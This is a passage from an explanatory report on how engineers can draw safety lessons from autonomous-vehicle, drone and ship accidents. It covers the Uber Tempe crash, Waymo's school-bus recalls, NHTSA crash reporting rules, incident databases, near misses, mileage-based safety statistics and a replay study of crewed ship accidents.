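The lesson about labels passes all three. It applies to a pavement delivery robot that tells pedestrians from cyclists and to a crewless ship that tracks small boats, but not to a medical system that judges one scan at a time, because nothing in a single scan moves. To apply it, engineers would store positions separately from labels and test what happens when a walking person's label keeps changing.

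"Keep a human in the loop" fails all three tests, but the NTSB's findings about the operator support a much better lesson. The Board blamed her distraction on automation complacency, people's tendency to watch an automated system less carefully when it seldom fails. It cited research showing that people are worse at spotting failures in systems that rarely fail.

In an invented example, a car's software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its operator catches 95% of them, so one gets through every 20,000 miles. Engineers then make the software ten times better. The operator now sees a mistake only every 10,000 miles, gets bored and catches just 60%. One mistake now gets through every 25,000 miles, so the car is only slightly safer.

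Put this way, the lesson includes a mechanism and applies to any system that needs a person to watch for rare failures. A company that accepted the lesson would measure its operators' attention again after every big software improvement. The SASWG had already listed driver readiness among its challenges two months before the Tempe crash, but developers can't learn from a topic name alone that improving the software will make the problem worse.

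The tests check only whether engineers can use a lesson, so an unimportant lesson can pass them. Someone would have to survey other companies' software to find out whether only Uber's discarded past positions.

### When a safe response causes the harm

Two other accidents show why the mechanism matters. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then part of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet.

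A fix for that car would be to make it recognise this kind of crash correctly. A general maxim would be something like "reach a safe state after a failure", but Cruise's engineers intended the taxi to do that when it pulled over. A useful lesson, between these two in generality, is that a vehicle should locate the person it hit before it moves in response to a collision, and stay put if it can't.

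This lesson applies to delivery robots and to ships whose propellers could injure someone in the water, but not to fixed-wing drones, which can't stop in mid-air. It would change what the vehicle does by default after a collision. It is less clear what a car should do if it has stopped on a motorway or a level crossing, where staying put may be more dangerous than moving.

The British Army has lost several of its Watchkeeper surveillance drones in crashes. One touched down at an airfield in west Wales in June 2018, but its system didn't register the landing, so it began to climb away for another attempt. The crew saw it heading over the grass beside the runway and cut the engine. The drone glided on and crashed into a tree.

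One lesson from Tempe, where the operator intervened too late, is that people must be ready to take over. The Watchkeeper crew in Wales were ready and intervened promptly, but the drone was already dealing with the problem and they made things worse. The more useful lesson from Wales is that people who can override a machine need to see what it is about to do, especially when it has just changed its plan. That affects what designers show on the control screen and whether they require a second confirmation before the crew can cut the engine.

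Together, the two accidents suggest a broader lesson, that a response designed to be safe can do harm when the machine or its crew has misread the situation. If a challenge list included only that lesson and left out the details, an engineer would have to work out again which responses to examine, even though the two narrower lessons already show where to start.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo repeatedly drove past such buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an evaluation on 17 October. Its filing, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites media reports as the reason. NHTSA later said that in the first incident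 the taxi came out of a side street and turned across the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off.

Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so most of them would normally not have been investigated. But some school buses carry cameras that photograph every vehicle that passes while the stop arm is out, which makes these incidents unusually easy to report.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). Its taxis had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The feature had caused no trouble of this kind until Waymo released new software, dated 20 August 2025, that changed how the taxis predicted what other road users would do. The software could then classify a taxi that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to get out of the way.

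Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated all affected taxis between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

This account offers two general lessons. The first is that a vehicle that has stopped because a signal requires it to should not move for a lower-priority goal, such as keeping traffic moving, until the signal ends. The second is that a change in one part of the software can make an old, unchanged feature dangerous, so engineers need to retest old features after changing the predictions that feed them. The second lesson applies to any autonomous system that gets regular updates.

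Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo said it believed its taxis now did better than human drivers in these situations.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows that a taxi can pass a bus for a different reason. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a Waymo taxi stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

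In January, a Waymo taxi again passed a stopped school bus, but by the NTSB's account it first waited and asked for help, then moved after a person gave the wrong answer. The November update could have completely fixed the fault described in Waymo's recall filing and still not prevented this incident. For a challenge list, the incident adds the question of what a vehicle should do when a remote human assistant's answer conflicts with what its own sensors detect.

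On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said its recall update was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed.

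Most of the incidents came after the update, which shows that it didn't end the problem, but it may still have made them less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, from mid-September to mid-November 2025, whereas nearly a year passed between the end of the update and the query. Even excluding the long school holidays, most incidents could fall in the later period if the rate had dropped by half. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's taxis met before and after it.

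Waymo's reply is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The company says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but a taxi gets a citation only if somebody records the incident and the authorities act on it, and most schools are closed for much of the time between March and November.

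Later in November Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the taxis had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The hand-signal failures may have involved a different fault from the school bus failures. But an engineer who had learned from the school bus failures that a stopped vehicle should wait until the signal ends, and not just that it should stay stopped for school buses, would have had good reason to test hand signals a year earlier.

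### How an investigator's model shapes the findings

The findings so far are mostly as investigators reported them. But every investigator starts with assumptions about what an accident is and where to look for its causes, and these affect what the report includes. Lundberg and colleagues (2009) summed this up as "what you look for is what you find". In the Toyota crashes, for example, one team attributed them to floor mats and another to software.

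Tempe is a subtler case. The NTSB states a probable cause for each accident and then lists contributing factors. For Tempe, the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone. The contributing factors were first Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and failure to deal with their complacency, and then the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's lack of oversight.

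The investigators could have chosen a different order. The operator's distraction is natural to list first because it was the last thing that could easily have gone differently, but Uber had put her alone in a car that it knew would make mistakes. Someone who compiled a list of safety challenges from the probable cause alone would write down "driver attention" and might miss the software entirely.

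The NTSB assessed Uber using the idea of a safety management system, which the ground transport industry adopted from aviation. Such a system has four parts: safety policy, risk management, checks that the controls work, and training and communication. The NTSB found Uber lacking in all four and recommended that it finish building such a system. The shortcomings were real, and Uber's own reviews also led it to reorganise. But an investigator trained in software testing would probably have spent longer asking why none of Uber's tests had revealed that changing an object's label erased its past positions.

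Macrae analysed the same crash with a different model, which treats accidents as products of technology and organisations together. Macrae labelled each relevant passage in 48 documents (18 from the NTSB, seven from Uber and 23 from the press), compared the labels and grouped them into broader ideas. This produced five sources of risk, none of them the main cause: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with what people know) and cultural.

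The press reports gave Macrae material that the NTSB had not explored, including claims that operators felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible. Macrae also reported, based on the NTSB's technical documents and Uber's reviews, that new software could go onto public roads without first meeting set standards on a test track, and called this "test permeabilities". A list of safety challenges could include a useful item on the standards software must meet before it is used on public roads, which a list maker who started from the NTSB's probable cause could easily miss.

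Some of Macrae's patterns also apply to other systems better than others. "Hazard masking" means that software processes information in a way that keeps the system from recognising a danger, as Uber's did by discarding past positions. An engineer can look for that in another system. "Governance gaps" covers missing safety plans and procedures, and investigators could probably find some of those in any organisation after an accident. Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on one case. It is useful for finding questions to ask about a new system, but not for judging which patterns are common.

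Safety engineers have the same difficulty before an accident, when they must decide which causes to include in their analysis. One popular method, the bow-tie diagram, puts a dangerous event in the middle, its possible causes on the left, its consequences on the right and protective measures in between. In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) compared this method with what investigators found at Tempe. They concluded that a bow-tie analysis would not have been enough to predict the risks, because it leaves out several of the roles and causes involved.

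They argue that such methods focus on technical failures and seldom identify whose decisions led to them. In their invented example, a car misses a stop sign partly because its engineers trained it on a public database of more than 100,000 road-sign images, some of them mislabelled. The database's creators never meant it for safety-critical use. An analyst who looked only at the classifier's failure would recommend a better classifier, but would not ask who is responsible for checking training data, a question that applies to medical systems and drones as well as cars.

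A list maker can partly correct for this by reading the factual sections of an investigation report before its conclusions. In the NTSB's report on Tempe, the details about labels, braking limits and the 37 earlier incidents are in the factual part. Comparing two analyses of the same accident that use different models also helps, though few accidents involving autonomous systems have been analyzed more than once.

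### Whether organisational causes carry over

Some safety specialists would say that the worry about new technology is overdone, because machines change but the organisations that build them keep making the same mistakes. They remove protections to save money or trouble, rely on tired or bored people to catch errors, and put nobody in charge of safety. If that is right, someone listing safety challenges can learn about flying taxis from old accidents in ships and factories, and it matters much less that a new system has no accidents to study.

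Automation complacency is the best evidence for this view. The NTSB cited examples from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and a passenger ship grounding it had reported on in 1997. It had also found that drivers relied too much on automation in two earlier crashes of partly automated cars. Uber could have predicted from 1990s research, without an accident, that the operator of a self-driving test car would stop paying attention.

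But complacency carried over because the Uber car had what causes it, a person watching an automated system that rarely fails. Waymo's taxis have nobody in the driver's seat, so that lesson doesn't apply to them directly. People are still involved, as the remote assistant's wrong answer shows, but the assistant was in another state, answering a question. Boredom may have played no part. The assistant might have had a poor view of the bus, too little time, or a badly worded question, and each would need a different remedy.

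Broad organisational findings also lack a comparison group. The NTSB gave good evidence for its conclusion that Uber had an inadequate safety culture. But it didn't examine Uber's competitors in the same depth, so we don't know how many of them also lacked a safety plan or rarely checked their operators but had better luck.

Waymo's case is a rough check on how much the safety arrangements Uber lacked can help. According to its own recall filing, Waymo had many of them: it monitored its vehicles in service, a field safety committee could order an urgent software change, and a safety board decided on the recall. This seems to have helped, since Waymo finished its update eight weeks after the first known case, though journalists and the regulator were also pressing it by then. But the arrangements didn't stop the faulty software from going out, and incidents continued after the update.

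Waymo's engineers could not have learned from general lessons about organisations that a feature for giving way to buses could send a taxi past children. To find that in advance, someone would have had to consider what the feature and the new prediction method might together do at a school bus stop. People listing safety challenges for a novel system can therefore borrow organisational items from older industries with some confidence, provided that the new system has the same kind of people doing the same kind of job. To identify the technical items, they need to study the system itself.

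## Incident registers, near misses and mileage

Accident reports leave out most failures. An incident register captures more of them by collecting brief entries on thousands of events, including bumps too small for any investigator to visit. That should help with two of the selection steps, reporting and investigation, but not with the earlier ones.

### The American crash reporting order

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated cars. Until then it had few sources of prompt crash reports, and these varied by manufacturer, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

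NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under some conditions, as in Waymo's taxis. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout.

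| Most serious result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag goes off, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | Report the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle | Report the next month | No report |
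| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |
| Near miss | No report | No report |

A company must report an alleged crash even if it has only read about the crash in a newspaper and hasn't checked the facts. Late or untruthful reporting can cost the company up to $27,874 a day for each violation. The order binds only the companies it names, but they include prototype developers, so a new kind of car can enter the register with its first crash on a public road.

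The $1,000 threshold dates from the 2025 amendment. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) explains that minor "fender benders" are less likely to give the agency anything to act on. The amendment also ended several reporting requirements, such as monthly reports from companies with no crashes and duplicate reports of the same crash. After considering fourteen public comments, the agency left the order unchanged and plans to make it a permanent regulation. It expects about 5,400 crash reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,700 on Level 2 systems.

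A new reporting threshold can change the crash record even if the driving stays the same. Suppose a taxi company has 100 crashes a year. In 40 of them its taxi hits something, and in the other 60 another vehicle hits the taxi. Half of those 60 cause less than $1,000 of damage and hurt nobody, so the new threshold excludes them. The company's reports fall from 100 to 70, and the share in which the taxi hit something rises from 40% to 57%. Someone comparing the two years might conclude that the taxis now crash less often but are more often at fault, though they drive as before. If the fleet and its crashes then double, the company files 140 reports, which is 40% more than before the threshold, while its crashes have risen by 100%.

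The missing crashes could matter too. If a car brakes hard for no reason, the driver behind may hit it, and a pattern of such minor collisions could expose the fault before anyone gets hurt. NHTSA accepts that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash while standing still, but it expects the more serious cases to still be reported.

Some gaps have been there from the start. The order requires a report only when there is physical contact between a vehicle and something else, so a taxi that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or blocks a fire engine, produces no crash report. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the head of the agency told companies in July 2026 to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of such interference. The agency can learn of these events from complaints and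 the press, but those sources are selective, which is the problem a register was supposed to reduce.

The companies also don't have to report how far their vehicles drive. Commenters asked NHTSA to require mileage, but it refused because it uses the register to spot defects early, not to compare technologies. That is reasonable for an agency deciding which crashes to look into, since it can ask for mileage later. But outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from the register alone.

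Readers of the public crash data can't always see what went wrong, because a company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An engineer would need these details to identify a mechanism to check for in another system. Under earlier versions of the reporting order, companies also sometimes reported a Level 2 system as an automated driving system or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the data.

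### A register built from news reports

The AI Incident Database covers far more kinds of system, from cars to chatbots. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, describes how aviation's shared accident records inspired it. The database began with more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press, grouped by event.

McGregor hoped that product managers and engineers would search the register before releasing a product. In one of the paper's examples, a Chinese camera system shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. An engineer who read about this while designing a self-driving car would know to test how the car reacts to pictures of people. A general register is useful because an engineer who read only car crash reports would never have come across this failure.

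Few entries work this well. Aviation's database relies on trained investigators, but this one relies on journalists, who seldom have access to the technical details.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, asked what else people could learn from the database. In March 2025 they downloaded all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. First they sorted every incident by who built the system, who used it and who suffered harm. Then they closely read the reports on the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had recorded a response. Finally they grouped similar incidents and compared those that had drawn a response with those that hadn't.

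The same organisation had built and deployed the system in almost 45% of incidents, so it was often clear who was responsible, but this didn't reliably lead to accountability. The database defines a response as a public official response from whoever was allegedly responsible. Of the 163 reports the editors had marked as responses, 97% didn't meet this definition, and many recorded the reactions of victims or lawmakers instead.

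Only five reports were official responses. One concerned a security robot that hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre, very probably the accident that Winfield and colleagues had learned of from a newspaper. The robot's operator published what it called a field incident report. But Richards and colleagues found that the organisation did not explain in any of the five cases what it had learned or what it would do differently, so an engineer would get no generic lesson from them.

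They acknowledge the database's limits. News outlets favour surprising and controversial events. Only a small fraction of the incidents in the news reach the database, almost all through reports in English, and a handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each. Seven incidents involve ShotSpotter, a product that helps police locate gunfire, perhaps because a few editors took an interest in it. The database also contains 41 Tesla crashes that harmed the company's own users. We can't use either number to compare how often these systems fail with how often others do.

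This rules out using the database to estimate how common a type of failure is, or to say that it is becoming more common. The number of news reports about an incident is also a poor guide to its importance. McGregor had expected that number to indicate public interest, but one prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues about adding articles only until they contained nothing new or time ran out.

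Someone writing a challenge list can still use the database to find incidents that have happened at least once. It includes a hospital program for predicting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) that made many more errors in use than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could adjust the program themselves. That one case justifies adding a question about who must check a medical system after a hospital changes its settings.

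### Why companies keep crash data to themselves

The best records of what goes wrong with automated cars belong to the companies that run them. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people working on automated driving at twelve organisations about why they don't share data on crashes and near-crashes. The interviews took place in 2023, with some participants from traditional carmakers and others from specialist firms.

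Earlier researchers had mostly blamed practical obstacles to sharing data, such as privacy and the volume of data. The interviewees thought companies could overcome these. Most companies already blurred faces, for example. The interviewees also agreed that sharing would be useful, and one complained that many test cars around San Francisco kept collecting the same data.

Companies were reluctant to share crash data because competitors could learn so much from it. Recorded crashes show which situations a company considers dangerous, how its sensors and software work, and where its cars still fail. They can also raise awkward questions about who was legally responsible. One interviewee's team had worked out that a person lying on the ground was a good sign that a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist, which helped it find such collisions in its recordings. Insights like this take time and money.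 Another interviewee's company employed 600 to 700 people just to label data.

A company that has found an important danger has a commercial reason to keep it quiet, even though its competitors' cars may share the flaw. A challenge list written from public sources will therefore lag behind what engineers at these companies know.

Sandhaus and colleagues propose several ways around this. Companies could keep their recordings private but describe dangerous situations for others to simulate. They could also help build a standard set of simulated tests, since each company has an interest in how regulators will judge its system. Universities could act as intermediaries, and governments could require companies to share what is essential for safety while letting them protect the rest.

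Sharing descriptions of situations looks the most useful for other industries. Uber could have reported that a pedestrian pushed a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crosswalk, without revealing anything about its software, and a rival could have tested its own car in the same situation the next day. But if the rival's car passed, its engineers still wouldn't learn that changing an object's label can erase its past positions, because Uber would have wanted to keep that secret.

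Twelve interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, and people willing to discuss secret work are probably more open than their colleagues. The industry as a whole may be even more reluctant to share.

### Near misses that look like successes

Near misses are much more frequent than accidents, so they should be a good way to learn early, but they can be mistaken for safe operation because no one is hurt. Suppose a delivery robot rolls into the road 20 times a year, and each time there is a 95% chance that a cyclist avoids it. On average it will hit one cyclist a year. But it has about a 36% chance of hitting no one in a given year, and its operator may then report a perfect safety record.

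Dillon and Tinsley tested how people judge such luck in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants read about the manager of an uncrewed space mission who had skipped safety checks to save time. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either went smoothly, ran into trouble and survived by luck, or failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and lower after the failure.

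In another experiment, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover in dangerous weather. Those who had heard that earlier drives in similar conditions ended safely were more willing to continue.

Taking comfort from a safe outcome is sometimes reasonable. If nobody knows how dangerous a storm is, ten safe drives through it are some evidence that it isn't very dangerous. But when the outcome depended on luck, as with the manager's mission, it is little evidence of whether the decision was sound. The participants were also judging made-up stories, so no real rover was at risk. Trained investigators might do better, particularly if their job is to look for problems.

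A register of near misses needs to record what prevented the harm. An entry that reads "Robot entered road, no injury" looks like a success. Adding that a cyclist swerved shows that the robot's own protections failed and that somebody else prevented the injury. It also suggests that a cyclist who reacted more slowly might have been hurt.

Adding more entries of the same kind may not help much either. *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Haunschild and Sullivan's study of US airlines from 1983 to 1997, found that airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had lower accident rates. The researchers suggest that varied causes make people search more deeply, whereas a run of similar events encourages them to settle for a simple explanation such as blaming the pilot. Mainly specialist airlines benefited, while generalist airlines learned more from other companies'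 experience and from better technology.

Accidents were not randomly assigned to these airlines, so something else about the airlines could explain part of the difference. Still, the study is some evidence for choosing a varied set of accidents when drawing up a challenge list.

### What miles without an accident show

Instead of studying failures, a company can point to how far its vehicles have driven without one. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r* per kilometre, the chance of having none in *N* kilometres is:

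*P(no accidents) = e^(−rN)*

By the usual cut-off, a clean record is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives *rN* = 3.0, so the 95% upper limit on the accident rate is about 3/*N*. Shuttle B, the small driverless service in the invented example, drives 200,000 km a year. After a year without an accident, its operator could claim with 95% confidence only that its rate is below one accident per 67,000 km. Its true rate was one per million km, and a shuttle with almost 15 times that rate would still have had about a 5% chance of the same clean record.

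Kalra and Paddock applied this to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

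Fleets have grown much larger since then. Waymo's recalls in November 2026 covered 4,488 driverless vehicles. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that each one drives 150 miles a day.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles (RAND, 2016) | Miles needed with none | 100 test cars | 4,488 taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years | 13 months |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months | 6 days |
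| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month | 2 to 3 days |

In February 2026 Waymo put its total at nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the upper limit would be 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, still above RAND's human rate. Waymo has probably passed 275 million miles since then, but its record includes a death. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo taxi, and killed someone in another car. Few people would blame the taxi, but the death counts here because the human rate also includes deaths for which the driver of a given car wasn't to blame. One death raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, so Waymo needs 435 million miles to bring the upper limit down to the human rate.

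Measuring a death rate takes much longer than setting a limit on it. To estimate the rate to within 20%, an analyst needs data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles of driving.

We already have enough data to compare driverless cars with human drivers on less serious crashes. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was injured. Human drivers don't report all their minor crashes, and taxis drive different routes and hours from other cars, so any such comparison requires adjustments that critics can dispute. But it would take a large error in the estimates to reverse differences this big.

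This comparison was possible because Waymo chose to publish its mileage. NHTSA is planning a separate rule on how to assess automated driving, and the Office of Management and Budget says the rule will include measures for tracking safety outcomes. If those measures include distance driven, outsiders could make the same comparison for companies that would prefer not to publish their mileage.

### The working group's objections to mileage

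Two months before the Tempe crash, Alexander and colleagues set out the SASWG's view that proving safety by driving is the most prominent example of a solution that is plausible in theory but invalid in practice. They gave three reasons for this.

They argued that the evidence is unstructured. A hundred million safe miles are evidence about the whole car, but they don't show how much the sensors, the prediction software or the map each contributed. Operators can partly address this by breaking down their results by type of crash, as Kusano and colleagues did, so a reader can see how the taxis do at junctions or around cyclists. But that breakdown is by situation rather than by component, so an engineer who wanted to use the same prediction software in a delivery robot couldn't work out from it how well the software would perform.

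Alexander and colleagues conclude that any change to the system invalidates all the evidence, because nobody can tell which miles still count. Waymo's school-bus failures support this, since an update made an old feature dangerous after tens of millions of miles. Operators can reply that large fleets rebuild their evidence quickly. If the 4,488 taxis in the table got new software every eight weeks, each version would cover about 38 million miles. That is far too few to estimate a version's death rate. At the human rate, though, there would be about 29 reported injuries over that distance, enough to notice if a new version were causing twice as many.

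Statisticians add that discarding all earlier evidence is too strict. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines a vehicle's driving record with engineers' confidence from other sources, such as checks on its design. As a simplified example, suppose engineers are 80% sure that a new version has a tenth of the human death rate, and otherwise think it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be about 97% sure that it has the lower rate. If they had started at 50%, they would reach only 89%.

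The extra confidence is justified only if the original 80% is. Engineers may have sound reasons for a figure like that when they make a minor update to a familiar car, but they can't base it on experience when the system is entirely new. An overconfident company could then get a good result just by assuming a high starting figure.

The working group's remaining complaint was that most miles are "boring", while we want to know how the car behaves in an emergency. This is a weaker argument about the overall rate than it seems, because emergencies are rare for human drivers too. If a company records all its miles on ordinary routes, emergencies should turn up about as often as in real use, so a low injury rate over 50 million such miles already takes them into account.

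The argument is much stronger for any particular emergency. Suppose one kind of flooded road turns up once every 10 million miles. A fleet would meet it about ten times in 100 million miles, and even if it got through safely every time, its chance of failing on each encounter could still be as high as 26%. The danger hardly affects the average, but it could become a serious problem if the company expanded to a city where roads flood every winter.

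The SASWG was therefore right that mileage can't explain why a design is safe, but too dismissive of the idea that mileage can show that a large, stable fleet has a low overall injury rate. In early 2018 no driverless fleet had come close to driving enough miles to show this.

### What a new system can gain from a register

Registers are most useful in the first years of service. Shuttle B has a harmful failure once every five years, on average. If it has 100 near misses for each harmful failure, its operator could record 20 in the first year. By the time anyone was hurt, the register would have about 100 entries, and if the operator also recorded the distance driven, it could see whether near misses per mile were rising or falling.

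An incident register has to record the right kind of event. More entries like those Uber kept before the Tempe crash would only have given more evidence of rear-end collisions. If its operators had instead logged each person they met crossing away from a crosswalk, and how late the car reacted, the company would have had a record of the danger that killed Elaine Herzberg.

None of this data exists before a system enters service, so even a perfect register would contain no entries about a crewless ship still being designed.

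## Old accidents re-examined as if the system had been autonomous

The designers of a crewless ship have no accidents of their own to study, but they can study thousands of accidents to ships with crews. For each one, they can work out whether it would still have happened with nobody aboard, and how it would have ended. A replay study does this for many accidents, using the records of an old system to get some evidence about a new one.

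In *Could the Introduction of Assured Autonomy Change Accident Outcomes?* (2022), Twomey, Hobbs and colleagues re-examined accident reports from air traffic control, aviation, roads and shipping. They considered what would have changed if an autonomous function had replaced or helped the human operator in the chain of causes. They drew conclusions about the benefits autonomy might bring from the themes that recurred.

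It matters a lot whether the system helps the operator or replaces them. If a system wakes a sleeping officer before the ship runs aground, that officer is still aboard to deal with a later fire, but if it does the officer's whole job, nobody is there to deal with it. Accident reports are useful for finding the benefits of autonomy because each one describes harm that something might have prevented. But reports on crewed ships don't include accidents that only a crewless ship could have.

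### A hundred ship accidents with nobody aboard

Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017), in *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, re-examined 100 ship accidents as if the ships had been unmanned. The accidents killed 63 people, and most happened between 1999 and 2015. The researchers used published reports from national investigators and similar bodies. Most of the ships carried cargo. They chose mostly accidents along coasts or on the open sea because they expected crews to board future ships for the trip into harbour.

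They asked whether each accident would have been more or less likely with nobody aboard and, if it had still happened, whether the consequences would have been better or worse.

To answer the first question, they sorted causes into 21 categories and decided whether each would lead to more or fewer accidents on a crewless ship. They judged that hardware faults would cause more, because nobody aboard could make repairs, and that badly planned voyages would cause fewer, because computers and staff ashore could check the plan. For the second question, they looked at what the crew had done after the accident and whether anyone could have done it from land.

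One of their cases is a fire on the container ship *Charlotte Maersk* in July 2010. A chemical exploded in the heat on the way from Malaysia to Oman. It was stowed in an unsafe position that complied with the rules of the time, so the researchers judged that a crewless ship would have been just as likely to catch fire. But the crew rigged hoses, cooled the surrounding spaces and opened containers to put out small fires inside, and even with outside help they needed at least 24 hours to control the fire. The researchers thought this firefighting would be nearly impossible by remote control, so they rated the consequences as worse without a crew.

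The table adds up the judgements they describe. Accidents not counted in either column of a pair would have been about as likely, or about as bad, whether or not the system was autonomous.

| Type of accident | Cases | Less likely without a crew | More likely | Milder consequences without a crew | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 16 |
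| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 47 | 16 | 12 | 51 |

Crewless ships do well at avoiding groundings and collisions, which often happen because an officer is distracted or keeps a poor lookout. They do badly once something has gone wrong, especially in a fire. Ten of the accidents would have been both more likely and worse without a crew, and nine of those were fires or mechanical breakdowns.

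The first result depends heavily on Wróbel and colleagues' assumption that the ship's control system would handle most conditions properly and detect unexpected situations in good time, which they admit is somewhat idealistic. Such a system can't make a distracted officer's mistake, so much of the fall in groundings follows from the assumption rather than from the accident reports. The scoring of consequences, however, tends to count against autonomous ships. A single job that needed a crew was usually enough to rate an accident as worse, while a milder rating required a death, a serious injury or a crew member who had got in the way of the response. The researchers considered only about 30% of their results to be low in uncertainty.

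The results also depend on which accidents were chosen. Groundings and collisions made up 52% of the sample but 73% of accidents worldwide. If the sample had matched the worldwide proportion, the share of accidents that become less likely would have been about 60% instead of 47%, and the share that become more likely would have been about 12% instead of 16%.

Someone writing a challenge list can ignore most of these percentages and use the individual cases. They show what crews do in an emergency, such as inspecting closed spaces, rearranging pipes to control flooding, and smelling leaking cargo. In one collision a crew had to abandon their ship, which raises the question of how a crewless ship would pick up survivors from a ship it had hit. An engineer can list all of these as challenges before any crewless ship has sailed.

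It is much harder to learn from the same reports how crews prevent accidents. Wróbel and colleagues said they could not assess this because they had studied only accidents that happened, and data on accidents that crews had narrowly averted were not public.

### Where the 94% figure comes from

The best-known argument for driverless cars has the same gap. People often claim that human error causes about 94% of car crashes and conclude that automation could prevent nearly all of them.

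The figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015). Between 2005 and 2007, researchers collected data at the scenes of 5,470 crashes across the United States, which they weighted to represent about 2.2 million. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%, and didn't know the reason in the remaining 2%.

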